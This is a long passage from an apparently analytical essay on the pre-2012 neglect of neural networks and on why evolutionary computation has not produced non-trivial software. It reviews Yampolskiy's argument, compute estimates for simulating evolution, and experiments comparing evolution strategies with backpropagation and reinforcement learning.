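Cardon and colleagues give the best evidence of neglect. They interviewed three French researchers who took part in the revival, and describe 1995 to 2007 as a time of refused papers and very little funding. The small group around Hinton, LeCun and Bengio relied on a single Canadian institute for support. Reviewers often objected that neural networks weren't convex. A support vector machine's error is shaped like a single bowl, so moving downhill during training always leads to the best solution. A neural network's error has many valleys, and there was no theoretical guarantee that training would end in a good one. LeCun replied that if a method works without a guarantee from the theory, the theory is the wrong one to use.

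The same interviews suggest that the reviewers had a point. The computer vision researcher who praised Krizhevsky said that "nobody could get those machines to work" except about five laboratories. The researcher also recalled LeCun visiting and saying that his ten-layer network did the same thing as the popular methods. His hosts asked what was new about it if it worked no better, and LeCun answered that there wasn't as much data. He turned out to be right, but when reviewers were judging the method, it was harder to use and no more accurate.

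Cardon and colleagues searched the Web of Science, a database of scientific publications, and found 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic AI. By their measure of influence, neural networks had clearly overtaken symbolic AI by the mid-1990s, which is when their interviewees say the neural network winter began. The citation counts and the interviews can both be right, because neither search includes support vector machines, the main rival at the time. The search for "artificial neural network" also finds papers by engineers and scientists who used networks as a tool and never submitted to a machine learning conference. The winter was real, but it seems to have been concentrated in a few prestigious communities.

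Neural networks regained some ground in AI during the "AI winter", the loss of money and interest that followed the failure of expert systems in the late 1980s, so their lag was not simply part of that decline. Haigh finds that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. The textbooks of the 1980s had dropped neural networks altogether, but the standard AI textbook of 1995 gave them one of its 27 chapters. They had survived in engineering and psychology departments, and disappointment with the older methods helped them return to AI.

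Experts also looked down on hidden Markov models until two rounds of public results in the speech contests of the 1980s changed their minds. Researchers could enter neural networks in public contests throughout the 1990s and 2000s, but outside a few tasks such as reading digits, the networks rarely won by a margin too large to dismiss. Once they began to, thousands of researchers took them up within a year or so. This suggests that poor results held the field back more than prejudice did.

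But poor results can themselves come from neglect, which Gwern calls an "epistemic trap". General methods that need a lot of computing power do badly when computers are slow, so they lose to methods with more human knowledge built in. They then lose funding, and without it nobody runs the many failed experiments needed to make them work. This changes only when computers become so cheap that researchers can run those experiments with hardly any money. Gwern concludes that nothing could have brought about deep learning in the 1970s, which is plausible. By the late 1990s, however, a computer could train a small recurrent network overnight, so more people with more machines might have found the right starting weights and momentum settings years sooner.

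Researchers' behaviour after 2012 also shows some inertia. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed the careers of more than 5,000 scientists active at leading machine learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet. Those who had been successful or belonged to established teams changed topics more slowly. Scientists who stayed closer to their earlier work tended to publish more papers but, after the field turned to deep learning, to receive fewer citations. This doesn't prove that their work had become worse, because citations measure attention, which had moved elsewhere. The study can't show whether the same people had held neural networks back before 2012.

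In image recognition, more generous funding could have produced AlexNet about three years earlier at most using CUDA and ImageNet, which date from 2007 and 2009. To gain more time, someone would also have had to pay for the photographs, the labels and a large cluster. In speech recognition, large collections of transcribed recordings existed well before 2009, so neglect may have delayed progress for longer.

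## Does the same explanation hold for evolutionary computation?

Yampolskiy discussed neural networks only to help explain why nobody really evolves software. On 1 April 2016 he posted a joke that Google was laying off programmers because it would evolve its software instead, and a few journalists asked him for interviews. He then looked for an existing explanation, found no definitive one and wrote his 2018 paper to provide one.

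### Why nobody evolves software

Yampolskiy sets a modest standard for success. An evolutionary algorithm must produce a non-trivial program, meaning one that would take an average experienced programmer at least an hour to write. It must do so from scratch and without human help, although it may use existing libraries. Yampolskiy went through surveys of the field and its best-known results and found nothing that qualified. In his view, the results that others had called competitive with human work were just optimisations.

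One of Yampolskiy's examples is a 2017 preprint in which Becker and Gottschlich announced that their genetic algorithm wrote complete programs. He suggested "Brute Forcing Strings" as a better title. The algorithm took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", with random characters left over in the code, and 6,057,200 generations to evolve one that printed "I love all humans".

That criticism is a little unfair, because the program was evolving. If only perfect output had counted, 15 more characters would have made the search at least 27¹⁵ times longer, or more than 10²¹ times. It became about a thousand times longer, so the fitness function must have rewarded output that was nearly right. Even so, the result was far short of what a person could program in an hour.

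Yampolskiy considered six explanations for the lack of evolved software.

| Possible explanation | His assessment |
| --- | --- |
| Researchers programmed the algorithms badly | highly unlikely, since thousands of them have tried |
| The algorithms leave out part of evolution | critics should specify the missing part and simulate it |
| The environment is too simple or the fitness function is poor | the internet and virtual worlds seem complex enough |
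| Computers are too slow or have too little memory | possible, and he examines it at length |
| Software can't evolve in small steps | possible, but then the accepted explanation of the origin of species would be wrong too |
| Darwin's theory is incomplete or wrong | an extraordinary claim, to consider only after ruling out the others |

He then brought in neural networks, quoted the four factors and called them a "very-likely explanation" for evolutionary computation as well. But the analysis that follows covers only computing power, not software engineering or algorithmic innovations. He had already dismissed the closest equivalent of data, the environment that determines how well each candidate scores. He argued that self-modifying viruses spread on the internet and that virtual worlds such as Second Life are more complex than the early Earth. Complexity alone isn't enough, though, because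 evolution also needs an environment that rewards small improvements.

Yampolskiy also gives conflicting explanations in his abstract and conclusion. In the abstract he blames computational complexity, but in the conclusion he says hill climbing fails because the space of working programs is very large and discrete. The two can be reconciled if a large, discrete space makes the search take too long, but then the comparison between today's supercomputers and the biosphere matters little, because faster machines barely help with such a search.

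The conclusion also adopts the explanation on his list that he said would undermine Darwin. He reasoned that animals are solutions to problems set by their environment, so if solutions can't evolve in software, they shouldn't evolve in nature. That doesn't follow, because evolution could work well on bodies and badly on programs written in ordinary programming languages. A small change in a gene may make a leg slightly longer, while a small change in a program may stop it from running.

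### The cost of repeating natural evolution

Yampolskiy took many of his figures from Shulman and Bostrom (2012), who asked in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* whether engineers could produce human-level intelligence by running evolution on a computer. They counted only nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, because engineers don't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells. Testing each candidate would probably require simulating its brain, so they used the number of neurons to estimate how much computation the tests would take.

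1. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. At 100,000 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, they have 10²⁴ neurons. This is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand.
2. Allowing for all other animals raises the total to 10²⁵ neurons.
3. A very simple model of a neuron takes 1,000 FLOP to simulate one second, so all the neurons together take 10²⁸ FLOP.
4. Squeezing a billion years into one year means running a billion times faster than nature, which takes 10³⁷ FLOP per second.
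5. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the whole run takes about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

The 1,000 FLOP figure is reasonable and is consistent with Moravec's figure for each neuron. Carlsmith's method gives between 36 and 36,000 FLOP per second for a fly neuron, which has about 360 synapses on average.

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Repeating evolution would take about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP, or 600 million billion times as much. Companies may have trained larger models without publishing the figures, but even a run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's would still be far too small. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would be big enough to repeat evolution around 2050. But at the energy efficiency of an H100 chip, that run would use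 about as much energy as the Sun gives off in six days, so the trend can't continue that far without vastly more efficient computers.

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second for the one-year run, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The lower end doesn't match their own inputs.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per neuron per simulated second | FLOP per second for a one-year run |
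| --- | --- | --- |
| higher-level model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| very simple | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| realistic, with each neuron divided into many parts | 1.2 to 12 billion | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

To reach 10³¹, each neuron would have to take a thousandth of an operation per second, or one every 17 minutes, so the low end should be about 10³⁴. This doesn't change the conclusion that a century of Moore's law would not be enough. Computers were then becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years, and the fastest supercomputer ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At that pace, a supercomputer would reach 10³¹ in 100 years and 10³⁴ in 120. Yampolskiy repeated the published range uncorrected.

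He also quotes Matt Mahoney, who counted the copying of DNA and the other work of cells and arrived at about 10⁵⁰ operations. Mahoney put worldwide computing power at 10²⁰ operations per second in 2015, assumed it would grow tenfold every five years, and expected computers to be powerful enough by about 2080. The world's computers would then perform 10³³ operations per second, but that only matches nature's speed, so 10⁵⁰ operations would still take about three billion years. Finishing within a year would require nearly 50 more years of the same growth.

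Engineers could probably evolve intelligence with less computation than nature used. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution isn't directed at intelligence, that it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and that much of its selection comes from contests between parasites and immune systems. They say avoiding such waste could reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but that they have no basis for choosing between these figures. Reducing the central estimate to the amount of computation used to train Grok 4 would require savings of nearly 18 orders of magnitude.

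In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, Hannun (2021) proposes another way to save effort: starting the simulation with the equivalent of the first large multicellular organisms. People understand these organisms fairly well, and evolution had already done most of its slow preparatory work by the time they appeared. But by his timeline they appeared only about a billion years ago, so Shulman and Bostrom's estimate already includes that saving.

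The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. If the environment took as much computation as the brains, the total would only double, and every square metre of the Earth's surface would get 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per simulated second. That is about twenty times what a typical GPU of 2010 could do in a second, and probably enough to simulate moving bodies, weather and plants. Simulating every molecule would be infeasible, and Shulman and Bostrom doubt that it would be necessary. Using robots in the real world would avoid the simulation, but could take millions of years.

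These figures apply to evolving a human brain, whereas Yampolskiy asked about evolving a program that takes an hour to write. The computation needed to run every nervous system for a billion years is almost no guide to how much evolving such a program would take. His comparison makes it plausible that nobody can repeat the whole of natural evolution, but it doesn't explain why the programs people do evolve are so small.

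### Earth may have been lucky

All the estimates assume that one run of evolution would be enough. Shulman and Bostrom explain why Earth's history can't by itself confirm this. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who can ask the question lives on a planet where it evolved. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the evidence we see depends on our being there to see it. If success is rare, an engineer might have to simulate evolution on a vast number of planets.

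How much our own existence counts as evidence depends on an unresolved dispute in probability theory. In one thought experiment, a fair coin decides how many people exist, ten for heads and a thousand for tails. Each person wakes up in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of a group of observers, such as everyone who might exist in this story. Everybody is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so learning that you are in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more observers. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you know your room number, and learning the number cancels this advantage exactly.

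Under the self-indication assumption, our existence strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because many more observers like us would then exist. If easy and hard evolution of intelligence started out equally likely, easy evolution would become 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard, and no realistic evidence could overturn that. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observations.

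Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is not evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, but other facts about evolution are. We would exist even if intelligence had evolved only in our own line of ancestors, yet octopuses have memory and use tools. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this evidence unbiased, but Shulman and Bostrom caution that all these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor. Nervous systems evolved only once, so their evolution could still have taken extraordinary luck.

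Timing limits how many such steps there were. A step is hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ, so planets that complete many hard steps usually do so near the end of their habitable period. The Earth may have about a fifth of its habitable period left. If seven hard steps were needed, 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the planets that completed them would have done so as early as ours. Under this model, hundreds of hard steps are practically impossible, but a few are compatible with the evidence.

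Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observation selection weakens the argument from evolution but does not defeat it. Even one hard step after the first nervous systems could greatly increase the compute a simulation needs. If evolution gets past that step in only one run in a thousand, the expected compute rises from 3 × 10⁴⁴ to 3 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

### What evolutionary programs leave out

The algorithms may also differ from natural evolution in ways that more computing power wouldn't fix. Miikkulainen and Forrest (2021) compared the two on six features in *A biological perspective on evolutionary computation* and suggested how to improve the algorithms on each.

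| Feature | In evolutionary computation | Suggested remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-endedness | beginning to appear | larger scale |
| Several goals at once | usually specified by the designer | larger scale |
| Co-evolution, in which species adapt to one another | limited and scripted | larger scale |
| Neutral changes and random drift | minimal | closer imitation of biology |
| Complex mapping from genes to bodies | mostly direct or simple | closer imitation of biology |
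| Major transitions | minor, and mostly engineered | better biological theory |

The features marked for larger scale best support Yampolskiy's explanation. Miikkulainen and Forrest think that bigger populations and richer environments would let evolution find its own goals and keep producing new things. This is a forecast, and they also mention an obstacle. When a program scores candidates only by an overall result, such as winning a game, the score is often too weak a signal for evolution to make progress, and more computing power doesn't help if all the candidates lose.

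In nature, large populations under weak selection keep many genetic changes that are slightly harmful or have no effect on fitness, and some of these later become part of something valuable. Most evolutionary algorithms save time by using small populations and strong selection. They discard such changes almost immediately, so the population soon settles on a local optimum. Weaker selection needs more generations, and researchers also have to choose to use it.

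The mapping from genes to bodies matters because most programs store the solution directly, for example with one gene per network weight. DNA instead guides a long process of growth in which genes, cells and surroundings affect one another. A major transition creates a new kind of individual, as when single cells joined to form animals. Miikkulainen and Forrest say that biologists can describe these transitions but don't yet know how they happened, so programmers have no mechanism to copy.

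A workshop at the Santa Fe Institute took up the same comparison that year. *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) reports that Ken Stanley described a simulation in which mazes evolved together with the programs that solved them. A program could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one program solved it. Each maze allowed only a limited number of programs to reproduce, so they couldn't all specialise in the easiest one. Both the mazes and the programs became more complex and more varied. But the mazes could never evolve into another kind of environment, and Stanley considered the poverty of simulated environments a major limitation. That suggests Yampolskiy dismissed the environment too quickly.

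Another participant thought the main problem might be a lack of time, since animal bodies drew on billions of years of innovation by microbes. If so, a better algorithm would not make up for too little running time.

Yampolskiy cites a theorem that seems to set a stricter limit, though it isn't much of an obstacle in practice. Computers usually take their random numbers from a short formula, so an evolutionary program's output can't contain more information than the program itself, apart from a small constant. Information here means the length of the shortest program that could produce the output. Even so, a short program could try every possible piece of software in order of length until one passed a given set of tests. It would eventually find anything the tests could identify, however complicated, but would take far too long.

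### What a score reveals compared with a gradient

Backpropagation calculates how fast a neural network's error changes with each weight, using about as much computation as three ordinary runs of the network. For AlexNet, this produces 60 million numbers. Ordinary evolutionary computation has no equivalent and gets only one number per run, the fitness score.

Recovering AlexNet's gradient from scores, by changing one weight at a time, would take about 20 million times as much computation as backpropagation. That factor is larger than the three- to six-millionfold hardware speedup that Cireşan and colleagues estimated for the two decades from 1991 to 2011.

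Evolution strategies change all the weights at random at the same time instead of testing each one separately. With 60 million weights, though, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so a small random step typically moves only about 1/7,700 as far up or down the slope as a step of the same length along the gradient. The program can average over many random steps, but it generally needs roughly as many runs as there are weights to get an accurate direction.

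Natural selection also works with a poor signal, because an animal's death doesn't reveal which gene was responsible. But about a trillion generations have passed since life began, according to an estimate that Yampolskiy quotes. If each generation had determined just one bit, the total would be hundreds of times the few billion bits in a human genome. A computer that tested one generation per second would need about 32,000 years to run a trillion.

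The comparison with AlexNet favours backpropagation, because researchers designed such networks so that a small change in a weight causes a small change in the error. Millhouse and colleagues report that Josh Bongard asked how anyone could work out from a virtual fish's swimming speed exactly how to change its body. Researchers had only recently found ways to do this, and only by restricting the possible designs. Most programs also have parts, such as an "if", that can't be increased by a tiny amount. People often use evolution because they have no gradient.

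The on-or-off units of the 1960s also left neural networks without a gradient. Researchers solved this by switching to smooth units and backpropagation, and faster computers would not have solved it. If evolving software still lacks a comparable change, it is now closer to neural networks in 1965 than in 1995, and the four factors don't explain what is missing.

At the workshop, Darrell Whitley described a class of problems where an evolutionary algorithm can use something similar to a gradient. The candidates are strings of bits, and the score is a sum of many parts that each depend on only a few bits. Flipping one bit then changes only the parts that contain it. An algorithm that uses this structure can track which flips would improve the score, with a small, fixed amount of computation per move. It still mutates and recombines candidates, but it no longer has to treat the fitness function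 as a black box. Many scheduling and routing problems have this form. It is much less clear how to divide the score of a whole computer program in the same way.

### When more computing power helps

Researchers picture the search as a landscape in which nearby points are similar candidates and height is the fitness score. Evolution can climb a smooth slope in small steps, but on a flat plain with a single spike it can only move at random until it lands on the spike by chance.

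Suppose the solution is a string of 100 bits. A simple evolutionary algorithm keeps one string, copies it with a 1% chance of flipping each bit, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well. If every correct bit adds to the score, the chance of correcting one particular wrong bit without changing anything else is about 1 in 270. With 50 wrong bits, an improvement takes about 270/50, or five to six tries, and the last wrong bit takes about 270. Correcting all 50 takes about 1,200 tries in total. The standard approximation, e × n × ln n with n = 100, gives about 1,250.

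When only the complete solution scores, a 100-bit string with 99 correct bits does no better than one with none, so the search takes on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ tries.

| | Every correct bit scores | Only the complete solution scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tries needed for 100 bits | about 1,250 | about 10³⁰ |
| Time at a million tries per second | about a millisecond | about 4 × 10¹⁶ years |
| Longest string within reach with 1,000 times as many tries | about 43,000 bits | 110 bits |

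The last row shows why it matters whether Yampolskiy's abstract or his conclusion is right. A thousandfold increase in computing power helps enormously on the smooth slope but adds only ten bits on the flat plain.

Richard Dawkins illustrated the same contrast with a program that evolves a 28-letter line from Shakespeare. *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* reports that it needed 43 rounds, whereas typing at random would take much longer than the lifetime of the universe. Each round tests many copies and keeps the one most like the target, so the program makes more than 43 tries. It can make this comparison only because it is given the target in advance. Someone evolving new software has no finished version to compare with and needs another way to recognise a half-working program.

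Partial credit for groups of bits can be enough. If the 100 bits form ten blocks of ten, and each block scores only when it is complete, the simple algorithm needs tens of thousands of tries. It gets no guidance within a block, but a block has only 1,024 possible settings. The equivalent for software would be to reward each working subroutine separately. A programmer can write tests that do this, but then a person has already divided up the problem, which is a large part of an hour's programming.

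The evidence about the landscape of real programs is mixed. Woodward and Bai argued in a 2009 critique, which Yampolskiy quotes, that code is too fragile to evolve. Exchanging pieces between two programs often fails because a piece makes sense only in its original place, and the evolved programs they found in the literature had at most two nested loops. But Miikkulainen and Forrest report that up to 30 to 40% of random changes to human-written source code don't affect which tests it passes, even when the changes are in code that the tests run. Existing programs therefore have many working neighbours, and evolution could drift from one to the next.

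This makes it plausible that evolution can repair or speed up an existing program, although the tests may miss some of the damage. It doesn't show that a path of small improvements leads from random code to a working program. Yampolskiy asked about starting from scratch, where there are no working neighbours.

### Fewer dimensions and better encodings

Comparing gradients with scores can exaggerate evolution's disadvantage. Suppose a network has 60 million weights, but its score depends on only 1,000 combinations of them. An evolution strategy then only has to estimate the slope in those 1,000 directions, and a few thousand runs can be enough. It doesn't need to know the directions in advance, because changes in all other directions don't affect the score.

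A few thousand runs are still far more than backpropagation needs, but a cluster can do them in parallel with little communication. That avoids much of the waiting that made clusters a poor way to train networks before GPUs. The number of dimensions that matter in practice depends on the task, and the large experiments with evolution strategies since 2017 are better evidence than any general argument.

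A better encoding can also turn a rough landscape into a smoother one. In ordinary binary code, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so getting from one to the other means flipping four bits at once. In Gray code, an alternative numbering, they are 0100 and 1100, which differ in only one bit. If 8 is slightly better than 7, evolution can get there by flipping that bit.

Indirect encodings go further and let one gene affect many parts of the solution. If a 100-bit answer consists of the same ten bits repeated ten times, a genome that stores only the pattern has 1,024 possible settings instead of 2¹⁰⁰. The search can then succeed even if the score rewards only the complete solution. But the encoding has to suit the problem. If the answer has no such pattern, the ten-bit genome can't represent it, and an encoding that only renames the 2¹⁰⁰ strings would not shorten the search.

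Hannun cites early work in which an indirect encoding for neural networks solved harder problems much faster than a direct one, and thinks it worth trying again on modern computers. Miikkulainen and Forrest agree that direct encodings can't reach biological complexity, but they cite several comparisons in which indirect ones did no better, and they think success will require closer attention to how organisms develop. Convolutional networks, which need fewer weights because they reuse their filters, show how much a suitable encoding can achieve. Programs would be harder to encode, because small changes in the genome would have to produce small, sensible changes in what the program does.

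## What happened when evolutionary computation was scaled up

Around 2002, John Koza, the main developer of genetic programming, and his group were running it for four weeks at a time on a cluster of 1,000 Pentium II processors. *Genetic Programming IV* (2003) compared the results with those from the machines the group had used since 1987. By the group's count, the computation behind a run had grown about 130,000-fold, and the results had improved from toy problems to designs worth patenting. One design was a set of rules for tuning industrial controllers, the devices that hold a temperature or a speed steady. It worked better than the rules engineers were using.

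Each processor completed 350 million cycles per second, so a four-week run took about 8 × 10¹⁷ cycles. If every cycle had done one useful operation, that would be twice the computation that trained AlexNet ten years later. The estimate is generous because processors waste many cycles, but it suggests that genetic programming used roughly as much computation as AlexNet. It produced patentable designs, not the kind of software Yampolskiy asked for. Koza's group also chose the building blocks, the simulator and the score for each problem, and improved its methods along the way, so faster machines don't fully explain the results.

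### Programs that copy themselves

Artificial-life researchers wanted evolution without a fixed goal. The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra around 1990, starting with a hand-written program of 80 instructions that copied itself inside a shared memory, with occasional errors. The copies competed for memory and processor time. Soon there were parasites of 45 instructions, which had lost their own copying routine and used a neighbour's. Hosts that resisted the parasites then evolved, but the runs later produced few new kinds of program.

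Avida, a later system, gives programs extra processor time for carrying out logical operations. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it to test how much rewards for partial success matter. The hardest operation compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they agree. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations were also rewarded, but in none of 50 when it was the only one rewarded. More computing power doesn't explain that difference. Avida's rewards also suggest why novelty levels off, since a program that can perform every operation on the designer's list has little left to gain.

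*Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (Alastair Channon, 2019) tested whether scale can prevent the levelling-off. Geb is a simulated world whose creatures have small neural networks for brains and compete directly, without a fitness function. Channon varied the size of the world, which limits the population, and the maximum number of neurons per creature. Complexity levelled off when he raised only one limit, but kept rising over the range he tested when he raised both. The rise was only logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in scale added about the same amount of complexity. This is good evidence that scale matters, but it also shows that extra computing power is wasted if another limit is holding evolution back.

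Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, but Verify*, draw the same parallel as Yampolskiy. They think a lack of computing power has limited digital evolution, as it once limited neural networks, and that chips built for AI could help. One of their examples ran on the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine, a single chip with 883,350 processors. The run simulated 226.1 million agents for 5 million generations in about ten minutes.

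At that speed, the trillion or so generations since life began would take less than four years, so the number of generations is no longer the main obstacle. But the population is still about 2 × 10²² times smaller than the estimated 5 × 10³⁰ cells alive on Earth. The agents are also tiny, because each processor has 48 kilobytes of memory for 256 of them. That leaves less than 200 bytes per agent, or about two lines of text.

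The run could not have produced anything new, because Moreno and colleagues used dummy agents to test a way of tracking ancestry. In an experiment on evolving groups of cells, a cluster of 64 processes kept 92% of its efficiency when the processes didn't wait for one another and 47% when they did. But Moreno and colleagues warn that not waiting can bias evolution on very large machines. On the wafer, too many lineages moved from the bottom to the top, apparently because migration was slightly uneven.

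### Neural networks, 2017 to 2019

Several groups also used evolution to build neural networks. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) evolved the weights of networks that played Atari video games and controlled simulated robots. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used a genetic algorithm on similar tasks. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real and colleagues, 2019) evolved the networks' designs and trained their weights with backpropagation.

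The competing methods were forms of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Two of them, A3C and DQN, use backpropagation to change the weights.

| Experiment | Scale | Compute compared with the rival's | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salimans and colleagues, Atari | 720 processor cores for an hour | about the same as A3C, with three times as many game frames | better on 23 games, worse on 28 |
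| Such and colleagues, Atari | population of 1,000 | a fifth of DQN's, with five times as many frames | better on 6 of 13 games |
| Real and colleagues, image recognition | 20,000 networks, 450 GPUs for about a week | the same as a reinforcement-learning search | better early on, similar at the end |

### The evolution-strategy update rule

Salimans and colleagues start from one list of weights. They make n copies, add different random noise to each and let each copy play. If εᵢ is the list of random numbers for copy i, σ sets the size of the noise and Fᵢ is the copy's score, the rule is:

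new weights = old weights + α × (F₁ε₁ + … + Fₙεₙ) ÷ (nσ)

The step size α works as it does in gradient descent. Changes that produced high scores count more in the sum, so the weights move in their direction.

Suppose there is one weight, w = 0, and the score is −(w − 3)², which is highest at w = 3. With σ = 0.1 and random numbers of +1 and −1, the two copies have weights of 0.1 and −0.1. They score −8.41 and −9.61. The sum is −8.41 × 1 + (−9.61) × (−1) = 1.2, and dividing by 2 × 0.1 gives 6, which is the slope of the score at w = 0, although the program never calculated a derivative. With α = 0.1, the weight moves to 0.6.

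With millions of weights the estimate is much noisier, so the program needs many copies of the network, which can run on separate machines. To work out the update, every machine needs the noise that the others used. Salimans and colleagues gave all the machines the same starting numbers for their random number generators, so each could recreate the others' noise. Each machine had to send only its score, a single number, instead of millions of weight changes.

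This made the method very fast. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in 11 hours on 18 cores and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores, so 80 times as many cores gave a 66-fold speed-up. By OpenAI's figures, A3C needed about 10 hours on 32 cores, or 320 core-hours. The evolution strategy used 240 core-hours on the large cluster, only about a quarter less computation.

Backpropagation's huge advantage over learning from scores alone, illustrated by the comparison with AlexNet, only partly applies to games. A program can't backpropagate through an Atari game to find out how a weight affects the final score, so A3C, like an evolution strategy, has to estimate the gradient from noisy trials. A3C also has to work out which of many actions earned a reward. Salimans and colleagues show that this makes its estimate noisier as the number of actions grows, unless it uses shortcuts that can bias the estimate.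 An evolution strategy doesn't have this problem, because it uses one set of changed weights for the whole game.

But more cores weren't enough. On some Atari games, networks with random changes to their weights just repeated one action, so all the copies played equally badly. Salimans and colleagues solved this by adapting batch normalisation, a technique from deep learning, to make the networks respond to small differences in the picture. They found the method brittle without this and similar changes.

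The exact form of the evolution strategy seems to have mattered less. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) reports that a very basic older version did as well or better.

### A genetic algorithm and a random control

Such and colleagues used an even simpler method on networks with more than four million weights. In each generation, the program scored 1,000 networks and chose the best as parents. It then copied parents picked at random from this group and added a little noise to every weight in each copy. It kept the single best network unchanged and never mixed two parents.

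Overall, the results were about as good as those of the reinforcement-learning methods and the evolution strategy. Runs six times as long improved the score on all 13 games, but scores rose far less than computing power did. The median increase was about 40% on the 12 games with positive scores.

Such and colleagues also ran a control that few of these experiments have. They generated networks at random, with no selection between generations, and kept the best. The genetic algorithm did better on every game with about the same amount of computation, and the difference was statistically significant on nine.

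But random search beat DQN on three games and A3C on six. One random network had a median score of 3,170 in 200 new games of Frostbite, while DQN scored 797 after more than a week of training. Some Atari games were evidently easier than researchers had thought, so beating DQN on them is weak evidence that evolution can solve hard problems.

On the walking task, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as the evolution strategy and did slightly worse. It also failed in a maze where heading straight for the goal leads into a dead end, as did every other reward-seeking method that Such and colleagues tried. The same algorithm reached the goal when they changed the fitness function to reward reaching new places instead of getting closer to the goal.

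Real and colleagues had an advantage over the other two groups. People had already designed the space their algorithm searched, a set of small building blocks that repeat throughout the network, and most designs in that space worked to some degree. Evolution was a good way to choose among these designs, but it didn't have to find millions of weights, because backpropagation trained each candidate. The best design, AmoebaNet-A, set a record on ImageNet after the researchers enlarged it.

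### Adapting language models

In 2017, evolution strategies typically used populations of thousands for networks with millions of weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used a population of only 30 for language models with up to 8 billion weights. It adapted pretrained models to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. The main comparison was with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that has the model answer each question several times, then uses backpropagation to make the answers that scored above average more likely.

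The evolution strategy beat GRPO on all seven models when both methods had the same number of answers scored during training. It probably also used less compute, because it needs no backpropagation.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with the same evolutionary program and a different implementation of GRPO. One of their models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, appears in both studies:

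| Countdown puzzles solved by Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |

The evolution strategy's result also improved, but GRPO's nearly quadrupled. The evolution strategy's large advantage in the first study therefore seems to have come from comparing it with a weak GRPO baseline. Abdi and colleagues compared the two methods on two models and four sets of problems, using roughly similar compute. GRPO was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by only a few percentage points.

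They also found that the evolution strategy damaged the model's other abilities. As training on Countdown continued, the model's score on a test of everyday reasoning fell by about 10% with the evolution strategy but stayed stable with GRPO. After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. Qiu and colleagues, however, had reported that a larger model trained to give short answers stayed closer to its original behaviour with the evolution strategy than with GRPO. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so it is unclear how general the damage is.

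A population of 30 may be enough because only a few directions matter when adapting a pretrained model. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites evidence for this from measurements of the error's curvature in different directions.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 5,000 random changes to a pretrained model with 7 billion weights, kept the best versions and combined their answers. On Countdown, this method was competitive with GRPO and evolution strategies, even though it did not improve the model in repeated steps. Random changes were more likely to help larger pretrained models, and helpful changes to small ones were so rare that finding them required more than random sampling.

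These results suggest that pretraining by gradient descent was mostly responsible for the success. It gave the model weights that even random changes often improve. The results don't show that evolution can find such weights when it starts from random ones.

### A population of a million

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, did start from random weights. The usual obstacle was that every copy of a network needs its own noise for every weight, and moving all those numbers leaves the GPU idle. Their method, EGGROLL, builds the noise for a table of weights from two short lists of random numbers. The noise for the weight in row i and column j is the product of number i from one list and number j from the other. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights therefore needs only 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million.

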